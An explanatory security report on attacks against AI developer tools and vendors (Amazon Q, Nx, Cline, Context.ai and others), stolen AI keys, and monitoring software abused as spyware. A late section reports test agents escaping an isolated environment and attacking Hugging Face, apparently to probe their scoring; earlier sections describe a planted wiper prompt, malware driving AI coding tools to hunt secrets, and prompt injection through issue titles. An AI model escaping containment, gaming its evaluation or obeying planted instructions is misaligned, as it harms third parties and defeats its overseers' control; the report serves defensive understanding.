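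The company also announced on 2 November that it would change how often it publishes releases and try a version with long-term support. Such a version normally receives fixes for longer without new features, so its users have fewer updates to install. That could ease the pressure for frequent releases that led LiteLLM to relax its approval rule.

A private registry for security fixes opened on 12 November. LiteLLM will use it to send fixes for the most severe flaws to organisations before publishing them. LiteLLM argues that attackers can now use AI agents to work out a flaw from its published fix before users have had time to update. The rapid attacks on the database flaw give this argument some support. But users outside the registry will run a vulnerable gateway for longer, and an attacker who obtains a private fix will know about the flaw before those users do. LiteLLM says it will still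 release every fix publicly eventually.

On 23 November the company announced that Trail of Bits, a security firm, had helped it harden the gateway and that more fixes were on the way.

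## Other hijacked AI developer tools and breached AI vendors

LiteLLM's attackers got in through a security scanner and later through a key that nobody had revoked. Attackers have found several other ways into AI products since July 2025. Five of the seven incidents below involve tools that developers install on their own computers. In the other two, Salesloft Drift and Context.ai, attackers broke into a vendor and used the vendor's access to other people's accounts.

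| Date | Product | How the attacker got in | What the attacker took | Time to discovery | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Amazon Q extension | A GitHub token with too much power | Nothing | Six days | None |
| August 2025 | Nx packages | Commands in the title of a proposed code change | Keys, files and private code | Four to five hours | Secrets of more than 1,700 users published |
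| August 2025 | Salesloft Drift | A GitHub account, by unknown means | OAuth tokens, then customers' data | About five months | 22 companies by September 2025 |
| February 2026 | Cline | A publishing token exposed through an AI agent | Nothing known | About eight hours | An unwanted agent, in about 4,000 downloads |
| March 2026 | Context.ai | Probably an employee's infected computer | OAuth tokens, then keys of Vercel's customers | About a month for the tokens | An undisclosed number of Vercel customers |
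| May 2026 | codexui-android | Unknown, possibly no break-in at all | Codex login tokens | About a month | No count of victims |
| May 2026 | Mistral's Python package | A developer's infected device | Credentials on Linux computers | About three hours | No count of victims |

For the tools, the discovery time runs from the malicious release to its removal or a public warning. For Drift, it starts at the first known break-in. For Context.ai, it runs from the intrusion to the company's announcement that tokens were probably stolen.

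Attacks on AI developers' software began earlier. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch's test versions. In December 2024, attackers hijacked the image-recognition package Ultralytics to mine cryptocurrency. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* compares the Ultralytics attack to a near miss.

### Amazon Q and the planted instruction

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. In July 2025, a hacker added a paragraph of instructions in English to the extension. According to 404 Media, the hacker told the assistant that it was an agent with access to files and the command line, and that its goal was to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete cloud resources.

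Ordinary malware contains harmful code, which a scanner can compare with known examples. Here the hacker supplied only a goal, and the agent would have had to work out the commands itself. The instruction was destructive, but the hacker could have used the same method to ask the agent to collect private files.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to a GitHub token in the settings of the extension's automated builds. The token had broader permissions than it needed, so the hacker could use it to change the extension's public code, and the next release automatically included the change. The hacker told 404 Media that the attack began with a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can submit. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the request to 13 July and the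 malicious release, version 1.84.0, to 17 July. AWS's account and the hacker's are consistent if the pull request started a build that exposed the token, but AWS doesn't confirm this.

AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. Outsiders could check this because the faulty code remained in every installed copy of version 1.84.0. Developers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that figure covers all versions, not just the malicious one.

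The hacker claimed the access would have allowed much worse damage, and AWS's description supports this. Someone who can add text to a release without a reviewer noticing can also add working spyware.

### How Nx lost its publishing token

Nx is a set of packages for building and testing large software projects, with about six million installations a week. Attackers put malware into it that used the AI tools on victims' computers, though Nx itself isn't an AI product.

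Like many public projects, Nx accepts pull requests from strangers and runs automated jobs on them. One job checked that each request's title followed the project's style. Juri Strumpflohner of Nx describes the attack in a post-mortem (Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*):

1. The attacker submitted a pull request whose title contained commands. The job inserted the title into its own script, so it ran the commands.
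2. The job had the project's permissions, not the stranger's, and could write to the repository. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023, but it left older ones such as Nx's unchanged.
3. The attacker used this access to create a branch with an altered publishing script, and started the publishing job on that branch.
4. The altered script sent him the project's npm token. He then deleted the branch and the records of the jobs.
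5. He used the token to publish malicious versions from outside the release pipeline.

Nx noticed that the new versions had no provenance, which its pipeline normally attached. But npm doesn't require provenance, so users' computers installed the packages anyway. Strumpflohner says the malicious versions were active for four hours. Kurmi (2025) puts it at just over five hours in *s1ngularity*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity.

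Nx used a type of job that strangers' requests can trigger and that runs with the project's own permissions. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* identifies this type of job as a root cause of an earlier attack on Kong Ingress Controller, a program that directs network traffic. Kong had already fixed the job, but the attacker found the old version on a forgotten branch.

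### Malware that asked AI tools to search for secrets

When installed, the malicious Nx packages ran a script that copied GitHub and npm tokens, and keys from the settings where programs usually store them. The script also checked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found in a mode that skips requests for the user's approval, and asked them to list files likely to contain secrets. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to find and steal data.

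The script then created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded everything there. Wiz thinks the attacker did this to stay hidden, since he didn't need a server that investigators could trace. Because the repository was public, anyone on the internet could read the stolen secrets.

An AI search is attractive to a malware author because he doesn't have to know in advance where each victim keeps valuable files. He can describe what he wants and let the agent look. Wiz studied a large sample of the leaked repositories and found that this often failed:

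- About half of the victims had none of the three tools.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The attacker tried three wordings, and the one that claimed to be an authorised security test led to refusals.
- Almost a quarter of the Gemini searches failed because Gemini restricts itself to the current project folder by default.
- Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

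The AI search took data in under a quarter of cases. It produced more than 20,000 files, but these contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000, so ordinary code that looked in the usual places found nearly all of them. These results reflect the tools and settings of August 2025, and a patient attacker could test the wording of the prompt before releasing the malware instead of revising it during the attack.

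GitHub took down the repositories, but almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. In a second round of attacks, attackers used such tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. These came from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. On 31 August, attackers used two compromised accounts to make more than 500 repositories from a single organisation public.

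Many employers didn't know about the leaks, which were often in employees' personal GitHub accounts, which company logs don't cover. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most said they hadn't heard about them before. The malware needed GitHub's command-line tool to upload its results, so the figure of 1,700 users also leaves out anyone whose computer ran the malware but couldn't upload the results.

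### Cline and the agent that read bug reports

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its developers set up a Claude-based assistant to sort bug reports on GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report and that the assistant could run commands while analysing it. A stranger could therefore put instructions in a report's title and get the assistant to run their code.

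The assistant had no permission to publish software or change Cline's code, but its job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly versions. A cache stores files so that later jobs don't have to download or build them again. An intruder could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then leave altered copies for the publishing job to pick up. That job would then run the intruder's code, which could read the publishing tokens.

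Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act on the report until Khan published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the assistant within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. When Cline checked npm's management page, the page showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

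Eight days later someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It differed from the previous version only in an added installation step that put OpenClaw, another open-source agent, on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, and Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

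Rizwan is right that OpenClaw is legitimate software, but too generous in saying that its installation posed no security risk. Criminals had written hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw a few weeks earlier, and an agent can do a lot of damage on a computer whose owner doesn't know it is there. Installing it isn't enough to give it access to the owner's accounts, though, and there is no evidence that the attacker tried to control the copies he had installed. Rizwan also says that nobody's data was stolen. The attacker's motive is unknown, but he could have used the same installation step to deliver a password stealer.

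The Nx and Cline attacks both relied on a job that treated a title written by a stranger as an instruction. In Nx's case this was an ordinary programming mistake, which can be fixed by making the job handle every title as plain text. The same fix wouldn't protect Cline's assistant from prompt injection, because the assistant had to interpret titles to sort them. Rizwan compares the arrangement to giving every GitHub user access to the project's command line.

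### codexui-android and its clean source code

codexui-android lets developers use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, through a web page on another device. It did what it advertised, and its public source code contained nothing harmful. Eriksen, in *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*, reports that the version on npm had an extra piece of code that ran before anything else. Every time the program started, this code read the file that keeps the user signed in to Codex and sent the whole file to an outside server.

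The server's address began with "sentry", the name of an error-reporting service that the program used legitimately. A developer who checked the program's network traffic would probably have mistaken the stolen data for routine error reports.

The file included a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new short-lived tokens so that the user doesn't have to keep signing in. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, says this token doesn't expire. If so, a thief could act as the user until the user or OpenAI revokes it. Removing codexui-android from the computer would stop further theft but leave the stolen token working.

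Eriksen puts the package's weekly downloads at 27,000. The Hacker News (2026) puts them at more than 29,000 and notes that the package was still available when it reported the theft. Two Android apps from the same publisher also installed the package. According to The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads*, the apps had over 60,000 downloads combined. One of them downloaded the newest version of the package from npm each time it started. Because the malicious code arrived later, Google's checks on the app would have found nothing wrong.

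It isn't clear whether an outsider compromised this product, as in the other cases, or the author added the malicious code himself. After Aikido asked him for comment, he wrote that he had lost access to his npm account and asked whether Aikido could remove the package. He soon deleted the message and posted a statement that didn't address the findings.

Eriksen's findings suggest but do not prove that the package's author was responsible. The receiving server's address contains the word "anyclaw", which also appears in the code of both Android apps. A stranger who had stolen only the npm account would have needed a reason to choose that name, such as wanting to blame the author. Eriksen also found a note in the package's leftover debugging files that the tokens should "always" go to this server, which shows that the theft was deliberate but not who planned it.

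### The worm that reached Mistral

A worm is malware that spreads on its own. A worm that targets software developers steals a developer's publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of that developer's packages. If another developer installs one of these packages, the worm can repeat the process on their computer.

In May 2026 a worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud spread from TanStack, a collection of packages for building websites. LiteLLM said the attack affected more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was the French AI company Mistral's official Python package, which developers use to send requests to Mistral's models.

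Mistral (2026) traced its part of the attack to one developer's device and found no effect on its own infrastructure. The worm published nine infected versions of Mistral's npm packages, none of which worked, because their startup script referred to a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version, which was available for about three hours, did work. When a program on a Linux computer loaded it, it downloaded a second program that searched for credentials in the background.

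Mistral normally published its Python package through a registered pipeline, as LiteLLM did after March. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) reports that the malicious upload bypassed that pipeline and that Mistral's public repository contains no version 2.4.6. So PyPI must have accepted another credential, probably one the worm found on the developer's device.

The Nx, Cline, codexui-android and Mistral attacks, like the October attack on LiteLLM, changed only the published package and not the public source code. Amazon Q was the exception, with malicious text in its public code that still got into a release.

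### Salesloft Drift and its customers' permissions

An attacker who breaks into a vendor can get its customers' data without publishing anything if the vendor already has access to it. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. To record these conversations, Drift connects to each company's account at Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer lists and correspondence. Drift's servers held an OAuth token for each connection.

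Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Mandiant found the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and that nobody knew how they got in. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. The Record describes months of reconnaissance before the attacker moved into Drift's Amazon cloud account and stole customers' tokens.

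From at least 8 to 18 August, he used the tokens to take data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. Passwords and second sign-in steps did not protect the customers, because Salesforce received valid tokens from a service the customers had approved.

Google's researchers first described the theft as a Salesforce problem, but on 28 August they confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

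Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025), but only 22 companies had confirmed an impact by early September. The lower figure includes only companies that had investigated and said so publicly, so the actual number of victims is probably between the two.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attacker manipulated Drift's language model. The same attack could have worked against any service that stored as many tokens, though AI vendors tend to collect a lot of them.

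### From Context.ai to Vercel

Context.ai sells AI software to businesses. In June 2025 it released a separate product, the AI Office Suite, that anyone could sign up for. Its AI agents helped write documents and presentations, and users could let them act in their other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account. This gave attackers a route from Context.ai's servers into Vercel's internal systems, even though Vercel had never bought anything from Context.ai.

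Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* says the attack probably began in February 2026, when a Context.ai employee's computer was infected with Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved passwords. The browser history showed searches for cheats for the online game Roblox, and criminals often hide Lumma in such downloads. The stolen data included logins for Google Workspace, Google's mail and document service for companies, and for several tools that developers use to run software.

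Hudson Rock calls the link "highly probable" because this is the only infection at Context.ai in its database. That is reasonable evidence, but the intruder could have used a method that such a database would not record, such as a fake login page. Trend Micro starts its timeline with the same infection. Neither Context.ai's statement of 19 April nor Vercel's bulletin mentions it.

Hudson Rock also says the attack "could have been completely prevented" if someone had acted on the stolen passwords, which Hudson Rock had held for over a month. The company sells a service that warns businesses about such passwords. Its report emphasizes the employee's access to settings pages on Vercel's site, but the addresses it lists are for Context.ai's own projects as a Vercel customer and wouldn't have let anyone into Vercel's internal systems.

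Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the company detected and stopped an intruder in its Amazon cloud account in March. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut down the servers behind the AI Office Suite. Context.ai realised only in April, after Vercel contacted it, that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

The delay mattered because shutting down a service doesn't necessarily cancel the permissions its users have given it. In this case, Google stores those permissions, and a copied token can keep working until someone revokes it there.

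One of the tokens belonged to the Vercel employee, who had granted the AI Office Suite "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace.

**Inside Vercel.** Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into the company's internal systems. The two bulletins don't explain how the attacker got from an OAuth token, which usually lets its holder read or change only certain data, to full control of the Workspace account. A thief who can read someone's mail can often reset that person's other passwords, but neither company says whether this happened.

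The attacker read customers' environment variables inside Vercel's systems. These are settings that a program reads when it starts, and developers often store database passwords and keys in them. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", after which nobody can read the value back. The attacker got only variables without this mark. Vercel calls these "non-sensitive", which is misleading because they can still contain secrets. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials immediately.

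Vercel first found what it called a limited subset of affected customers, and later a small number of additional accounts, but gave no figures. It also found a few compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to this attack. Someone using the name ShinyHunters offered the stolen data for $2 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). The asking price doesn't show what the data contained or whether anyone paid.

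Vercel maintains Next.js, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and an attacker who altered it could have reached many developers. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and Socket to check its npm packages and found no tampering. It closed the incident on 16 October, about six months after announcing it.

Context.ai and Vercel each put some of the blame on the other, CyberScoop reported, and both had a point. Context.ai lost the tokens and took a month to realise it, while Vercel let an employee give a product it hadn't bought access to its Google Workspace. Vercel describes the attacker as highly sophisticated, citing the attacker's speed and knowledge of its systems. If Hudson Rock is right about how the breach began, the attack also depended on someone downloading a cheat for a children's game.

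Vercel warned that the theft from Context.ai might affect hundreds of users at many organisations. It published the identifier of the AI Office Suite's Google connection so that other companies could check whether their staff had approved it.

### How thieves resell AI access

AI providers usually charge business customers for each request, so a working API key is worth stealing even if its owner has no interesting data. In 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking", though some people call it token jacking. Sysdig estimated that a single case could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

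The thief first checks whether a stolen key works and which models it gives access to. He could sell the key itself, but the buyer might use it up or pass it on. He can make more money by putting many stolen keys behind a proxy, a server that forwards requests like an AI gateway. Each buyer gets a password for the proxy and never sees the stolen keys. If a victim cancels one key, the proxy switches to another, and the buyers may not notice.

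Suppose a thief has 100 keys, and each can run $1,000 worth of requests before its owner notices. He can sell that $100,000 of usage for $20,000, almost all of it profit. The figures are invented, but they show why a thief can undercut any honest seller and why he wants a steady supply of new keys.

Several of the hijacked tools could provide credentials that give access to AI models. The Nx malware used AI tools to find files containing secrets, and most of the working secrets in those files were for AI services, including Anthropic and OpenAI, or for cloud platforms, which often sell access to models too. codexui-android stole only AI logins. Nobody has shown that the thieves in either case resold what they took. The best evidence of attempted resale is still that someone tested stolen Amazon credentials after October's LiteLLM compromise.

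The owner of a stolen key may first learn of the theft from a bill. If the owner pays a fixed subscription, the only sign may be that the usage limit runs out early. Requests from people who bought the stolen key will also appear under the owner's name in the provider's records, so the owner may have to explain a buyer's attempt to write malware.

Resale doesn't always expose the owner's private information. An API key often gives no access to earlier conversations, unless the owner has stored files or chats under the same account. A login token is more dangerous because it can open whatever the account contains, as Eriksen warns about the Codex tokens. Buyers are also at risk because the criminal who runs the proxy can read their prompts.

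### The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model registry. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

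METR concluded that these agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test's scoring worked. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target, and the agents didn't belong to the usual groups of attackers (criminals, state spies and insiders).

This makes the risk harder for a company to judge. A small firm with no money or secrets worth stealing can reasonably expect less attention from criminals and spies, but an agent might still attack it because one of its servers holds something useful for a task the firm knows nothing about. The threat of prison doesn't deter an agent, although legal liability may make its developer more careful.

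Hugging Face had an advantage over most victims because OpenAI, which was responsible for the attack, identified itself and published an account of it. But OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognise its own agents, and Hugging Face had to treat them like any other intruder until then.

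## Workplace monitoring software installed as spyware

A criminal can spy on someone's computer by signing up for workplace monitoring software, sometimes as a free trial, and getting it onto the victim's machine. He doesn't have to break into an AI vendor or write any malware. The software works as its maker designed it to, but the criminal sees the recordings instead of an employer.

Criminals used at least four workplace monitoring products as spyware in 2025 and 2026: Kickidler, Net Monitor for Employees, Controlio and Teramind. They used all four in attacks linked to ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand money to restore them. Teramind was also used in a scam that imitated Zoom and Google Meet.

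### Why security software lets it run

Monitoring software already does most of what a criminal wants from spyware. Teramind, for example, logs every keystroke, takes regular screenshots, copies the clipboard, and records websites, programs, email and file activity, according to Malwarebytes' *Fake Zoom meeting “update” silently installs unauthorized version of monitoring tool* (2026). It also keeps running after a restart. A criminal would need a lot of skill and time to write something as reliable.

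Antivirus programs look for known malicious code and for behaviour typical of malware, such as recording keystrokes. But an antivirus company that blocked every keystroke recorder would also disable products that employers had paid for, so it has a reason to leave well-known monitoring products alone. Kickidler says criminals installed licensed copies of its software, which antivirus programs don't block. VirusTotal, a site that checks files with dozens of security products, showed no detections of the Teramind installer when Help Net Security published *Fake Zoom meeting leads to silent install of surveillance software*.

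A scanner also can't distinguish an employer's copy of the software from a criminal's, because the program is the same. Phone-finding apps that abusers use present the same problem.

### The fake Zoom and Google Meet pages

Someone registered the address of the fake Zoom page on 16 February 2026, and Malwarebytes, a security company, described the page eight days later. Victims probably arrived through a link in an email or text message. The page looked like a Zoom waiting room and did nothing more until the visitor clicked or typed, so an automated scanner that only loaded it might have found nothing wrong.

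Then three fake participants joined the call one by one, each with Zoom's usual chime, and their conversation played on a loop. Choppy sound and a constant "Network Issue" warning gave the visitor a reason to think Zoom needed fixing. Ten seconds into the meeting, an update notice with no close button counted down from five. At zero, the browser downloaded the Teramind installer, and the page changed to a fake Microsoft Store page that appeared to be installing Zoom.

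The web page could only download the software, and the victim still had to open the file, although Malwarebytes' headline says the page "silently installs" it. The imitation store may have helped, because someone who believes an installation is under way is more likely to approve a Windows prompt.

The registrar suspended the address after a researcher complained. By 26 February, Malwarebytes had found a second site, still active, that imitated Google Meet. It showed a fake Microsoft Store page for an app from a company that doesn't exist. The site's address contained the word "interview", so it may have targeted job applicants. Malwarebytes thinks the different hosting shows that the operator had prepared a fallback. But the second site also used a different Teramind account, so it could have belonged to someone else copying the idea.

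### One installer for many accounts

Both sites delivered the same file under different names. Malwarebytes' *Fake Zoom and Google Meet scams install Teramind* (2026) explains how one file could report to several accounts. When the installer starts, it reads its own file name, which contains a long code identifying a Teramind account. It copies that code into its settings, and from then on the software reports to that account. Anyone can switch the file to another account by renaming it.

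An honest vendor might choose this design so that it can give every customer the same installer. But it also lets a criminal put "Zoom" in the filename without changing the program. The file is hard to block because security software often recognises a file by its checksum, which doesn't change when the file is renamed. Blocking that checksum would stop the criminals' copies, but also every honest customer's copy of the same version.

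Malwarebytes collected 14 names for the file, with 13 different account codes among them. Two of the names came from the fake meeting sites, and the other 12 came from public collections of files that people had submitted for testing. Malwarebytes warns that some of the 12 may come from lawful installations. But four of them include the name of Zoom, Google Meet or Adobe Reader, and an employer would have little reason to disguise its installer that way. Criminals may therefore have used more accounts than the two behind the known sites.

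The program was set to report to Teramind's own servers, where the account holder could view the recordings on a web dashboard. Malwarebytes' later analysis found Teramind's standard address built into the file, although its first article had described the server as controlled by the attackers. Because the program used Teramind's servers, traffic from an infected computer would look like that of any company that uses Teramind. The attackers controlled only their accounts, which Teramind could close to cut them off.

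This version of the installer had stealth mode switched on by default, so the victim would see no sign of the program. It ran as two background services that had names resembling parts of Windows and the highest privileges on the machine. If the user or a security program stopped either service, Windows would restart it within three minutes.

### How Malwarebytes tested it

Malwarebytes ran the installer on an isolated virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The first attempt failed because the installer quits if it can't reach Teramind's server. The researchers then redirected the server's address to the test machine. This time the installation worked, and the monitoring program began looking up the server about every 11 seconds.

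The test confirmed that the software installs itself invisibly and tries to report straight away. It didn't show any recordings leaving the machine, because the program never reached Teramind. It is safe to infer that a connected computer would send them, since the product is designed to send recordings to the account holder. The failed first attempt also suggests that some company networks may have protected their users by accident by blocking connections to unfamiliar addresses.

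In its first article, Malwarebytes said the installer deleted its temporary files and seemed to check whether it was running in a test environment, and treated both as deliberate attempts to avoid analysis. Help Net Security likewise wrote that the attacker had gone to great lengths to escape notice. But if the criminals changed only the file name, Teramind's developers wrote those features. Many ordinary installers also delete their temporary files.

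### Where the figure of 1,437 victims comes from

VPN Central's *Zoom Update Scam Hits 1,437 Windows Users with Hidden Surveillance* reports that the scam infected 1,437 people in 12 days, and Help Net Security mentions nearly 1,500 victims. Both figures come from Steven Lim, a security specialist who looked up the file in Microsoft Defender's data on 24 February. Defender had first detected the file on 11 February and gave its "global prevalence" as 1,437.

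Microsoft defines global prevalence as the number of instances of a file that it has observed worldwide. That number can include unopened downloads, copies on researchers' test machines, and lawful installations that use the same file, so it isn't a count of infections. Defender also saw the file five days before anyone registered the fake Zoom page's address, so the earliest copies must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from legitimate customers or another scam.

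The figure of 1,437 isn't a reliable upper limit either, because the Google Meet site was still delivering the file two days after Lim's search and Microsoft doesn't see every computer. Malwarebytes says it has "no visibility" into whether the campaign infected anyone. The published evidence doesn't confirm any victims.

### Teramind's reply

Teramind told reporters in February that it had no connection with the criminals, and it published a fuller reply on 12 March. In *Protecting Our Platform*, Kohen (2026), writing for the company, says that nobody breached its systems and that the criminals obtained a trial installer and distributed it without permission, against its terms of service. Teramind closed the accounts that researchers had identified and others that it found in its own search. Kohen doesn't say how many accounts there were or how many computers had reported to them. Teramind's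 records could probably show this, but Lim's figure can't.

Malwarebytes' findings are consistent with the claim that there was no breach, since the attack needed only an ordinary account. The two companies differ on whether the criminals altered the installer. Kohen calls it "renamed" in one place and "modified" in another, and later refers to changes to Teramind's underlying code. Malwarebytes also called the program "altered" at first, but then found identical copies on both scam sites and in the public collections. It also traced the stealth installation and the account switching to built-in features. Renaming is therefore the better explanation. Comparing the file with the installer that Teramind gave its trial customers that month would show whether it was altered, but neither company has published such a comparison.

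Teramind could have done little to prevent the scam if the criminals had rewritten its program. If they only renamed it, Teramind could have done more, because its own design allowed a stranger to sign up, download an invisible recorder and give it another product's name.

Most of the changes Kohen announced address that design. He marks each as either live or still rolling out.

| Change | What it makes harder | Status on 12 March 2026 |
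|---|---|---|
| No automatic free trials, and stricter identity checks | Getting a working installer anonymously | Live |
| No stealth mode on trials, and extra checks before paying customers can use it | Installing the software without any visible sign | Live |
| An installer that refuses to run under a changed name | Passing the file off as Zoom or Google Meet | Live |
| Automatic fraud detection | Keeping an abusive account open | Live |
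| A block on anonymising services such as VPNs and Tor | Using the dashboard from a hidden location | Rolling out |
| Installations that work with only one customer's account | Pointing an installer at a different account or server | Rolling out |
| A limit of five computers per trial | Watching many people from one trial account | Rolling out |

The first two changes would have been the most effective against the fake meeting pages. A trial installer now opens a window that names Teramind, explains what the software does and warns that unauthorised use may be illegal. Someone expecting a Zoom update would have a good chance of noticing that this was different software.

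The rule on file names might not have stopped the file from the Google Meet site, because that file still had "teramind" in its name. The check is also part of the new installer, so older copies don't have it. Kohen doesn't say whether Teramind's servers still accept computers that use them.

Tying each installation to one customer would stop criminals from reusing one file for many accounts. Until that change is complete, the identity check is the main obstacle for criminals, because without an account they have nowhere to send the recordings. But the check doesn't stop misuse by genuine customers, such as a business owner who gets stealth mode for his company and then installs the software on his wife's laptop.

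### Kickidler and the ransomware groups

Ransomware groups take control of a computer first, then install the monitoring software themselves. *Case Study* (Letailleur, 2025) describes an attack that the security company Synacktiv investigated. A system administrator searching for RVTools, a program that lists an organisation's virtual machines, downloaded it from a malicious site that the attackers had advertised. The download installed the real RVTools together with SmokedHam, a program that runs commands sent by the attackers. Minutes later, the attackers used SmokedHam to install Kickidler's recording program.

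Administrators are useful to spy on because they type the passwords to other systems. The attackers left the monitoring software on the administrator's laptop for weeks before moving to the company's servers. There they copied most of the shared files and set ransomware from a group called Hunters International to encrypt the virtual machines at midnight.

The evidence that the attackers got passwords this way is circumstantial. Letailleur thinks they "most likely" used Kickidler to watch the administrator and collect his credentials, but the program's logs contained little about how they had used it. Varonis' *One Small Click for an Admin, One Giant Breach for the Organization* (2025) describes a similar attack, in which the intruders took nearly a terabyte of data. They paused for several days after installing Kickidler. Varonis' main theory is that they were waiting for it to record more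 passwords, but it also suggests that the first stage may have been automatic and that nobody had started working on the attack yet.

Kickidler was more definite than either investigation, stating that attackers used keystroke logging and screen recording to steal passwords for virtual machine servers and cloud backups. It dated the misuse to May 2025, when the press began covering the story, although Letailleur had published his account in March. Kickidler said it would withdraw its free version and sell only to companies it had verified. Teramind did much the same ten months later.

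In early February 2026, a similar intrusion began at a European client of Orange Cyberdefense, with Controlio and Teramind used instead. *Smoking Out an Affiliate* (Bonnefoi, Pichon and Brossard, 2026) reports that someone there clicked on an advertisement for a fake version of RVTools, and the download again contained SmokedHam. The attackers used it to install Controlio and, less than a week later, Teramind on the same machine. Almost a month after getting in, they copied data to cloud storage, targeted the backup servers and encrypted virtual machines in the name of Qilin, another ransomware group.

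This case is better evidence of harm than the fake meeting pages because there was an actual victim, but it doesn't show what the monitoring contributed. Bonnefoi and colleagues suggest that intruders can use monitoring to learn a person's working hours and habits, then hide their own activity among that person's. The attackers also stole files from KeePass, a program that keeps passwords in an encrypted database. A keystroke recorder could have captured the master password for those files, but the investigators don't report that it did.

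Bonnefoi and colleagues attribute the intrusion, with moderate confidence, to UNC2465, a Russian-speaking group that has worked with several ransomware operations. They note that the intrusion closely resembles Synacktiv's case. If the same people were behind both, they had moved to other monitoring products after Kickidler began vetting its buyers. Two cases can't show that the vetting caused the move, but they suggest that one vendor's checks have limited value while its competitors still let strangers sign up.

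Teramind made its changes too late to help this victim, and some wouldn't have made much difference. Intruders who control a computer don't have to disguise an installer or trick anyone into opening it, and a limit of five computers wouldn't stop them from watching one administrator. Identity checks might have helped if the attackers used a trial account.

### Net Monitor as a remote control

Huntress' *Employee Monitoring and SimpleHelp Software Abused in Ransomware Operations* describes two attacks in which the attackers used Net Monitor for Employees mainly to control computers. The product can show and record screens, but it also lets its operator manage files and type commands on the monitored machine.

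Huntress, a security company, noticed the first attack in late January 2026 because of suspicious changes to user accounts. The commands came from Net Monitor. The attacker used it to download SimpleHelp, a remote support program, which gave them a second way in if they lost the first. They then tried and failed to tamper with Microsoft Defender, and tried to run ransomware called Crazy. They left several copies of the ransomware on the machine, which suggests that it didn't work. Huntress couldn't establish how Net Monitor got onto the machine.

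The second attack, in early February, began with a stolen account belonging to one of the victim's suppliers. The attacker used it to reach the server that manages the organisation's logins, and downloaded Net Monitor from its maker's website. The installer lets customers choose the program's name, so he made it look like Microsoft's OneDrive. He again added SimpleHelp, and set it to alert him when cryptocurrency terms, such as the names of wallets and exchanges, appeared on the machine. SimpleHelp also monitored for the names of other remote access programs, probably to warn him if somebody else connected.

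The two attacks shared servers and a file name, so Huntress thinks one person or group carried out both. It reports that the attacker sent commands through Net Monitor, but it reports no recordings made with it. The closest thing to spying was the keyword alerts, and those came from SimpleHelp, which isn't a monitoring product.

Net Monitor also reported to servers that the attacker ran himself, whereas the fake meeting installer reported to Teramind. Net Monitor's maker therefore couldn't have cut him off just by closing an account. To stop him, the victim would have had to find the program, block its connections, or already have a rule against unapproved installers.

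### Whether AI played any part

Teramind markets its product as AI. Its *PREDICTIVE EDGE, POWERED BY brAIn*, which was online before the scam, promises to move customers from reactive monitoring to "predictive intelligence". Teramind's *The Insider Threat Solution You Almost Missed* introduces Timmy, an AI analyst. Teramind says Timmy examines recorded behaviour and tells the customer in plain language what happened, why it looks risky and what to do about it.

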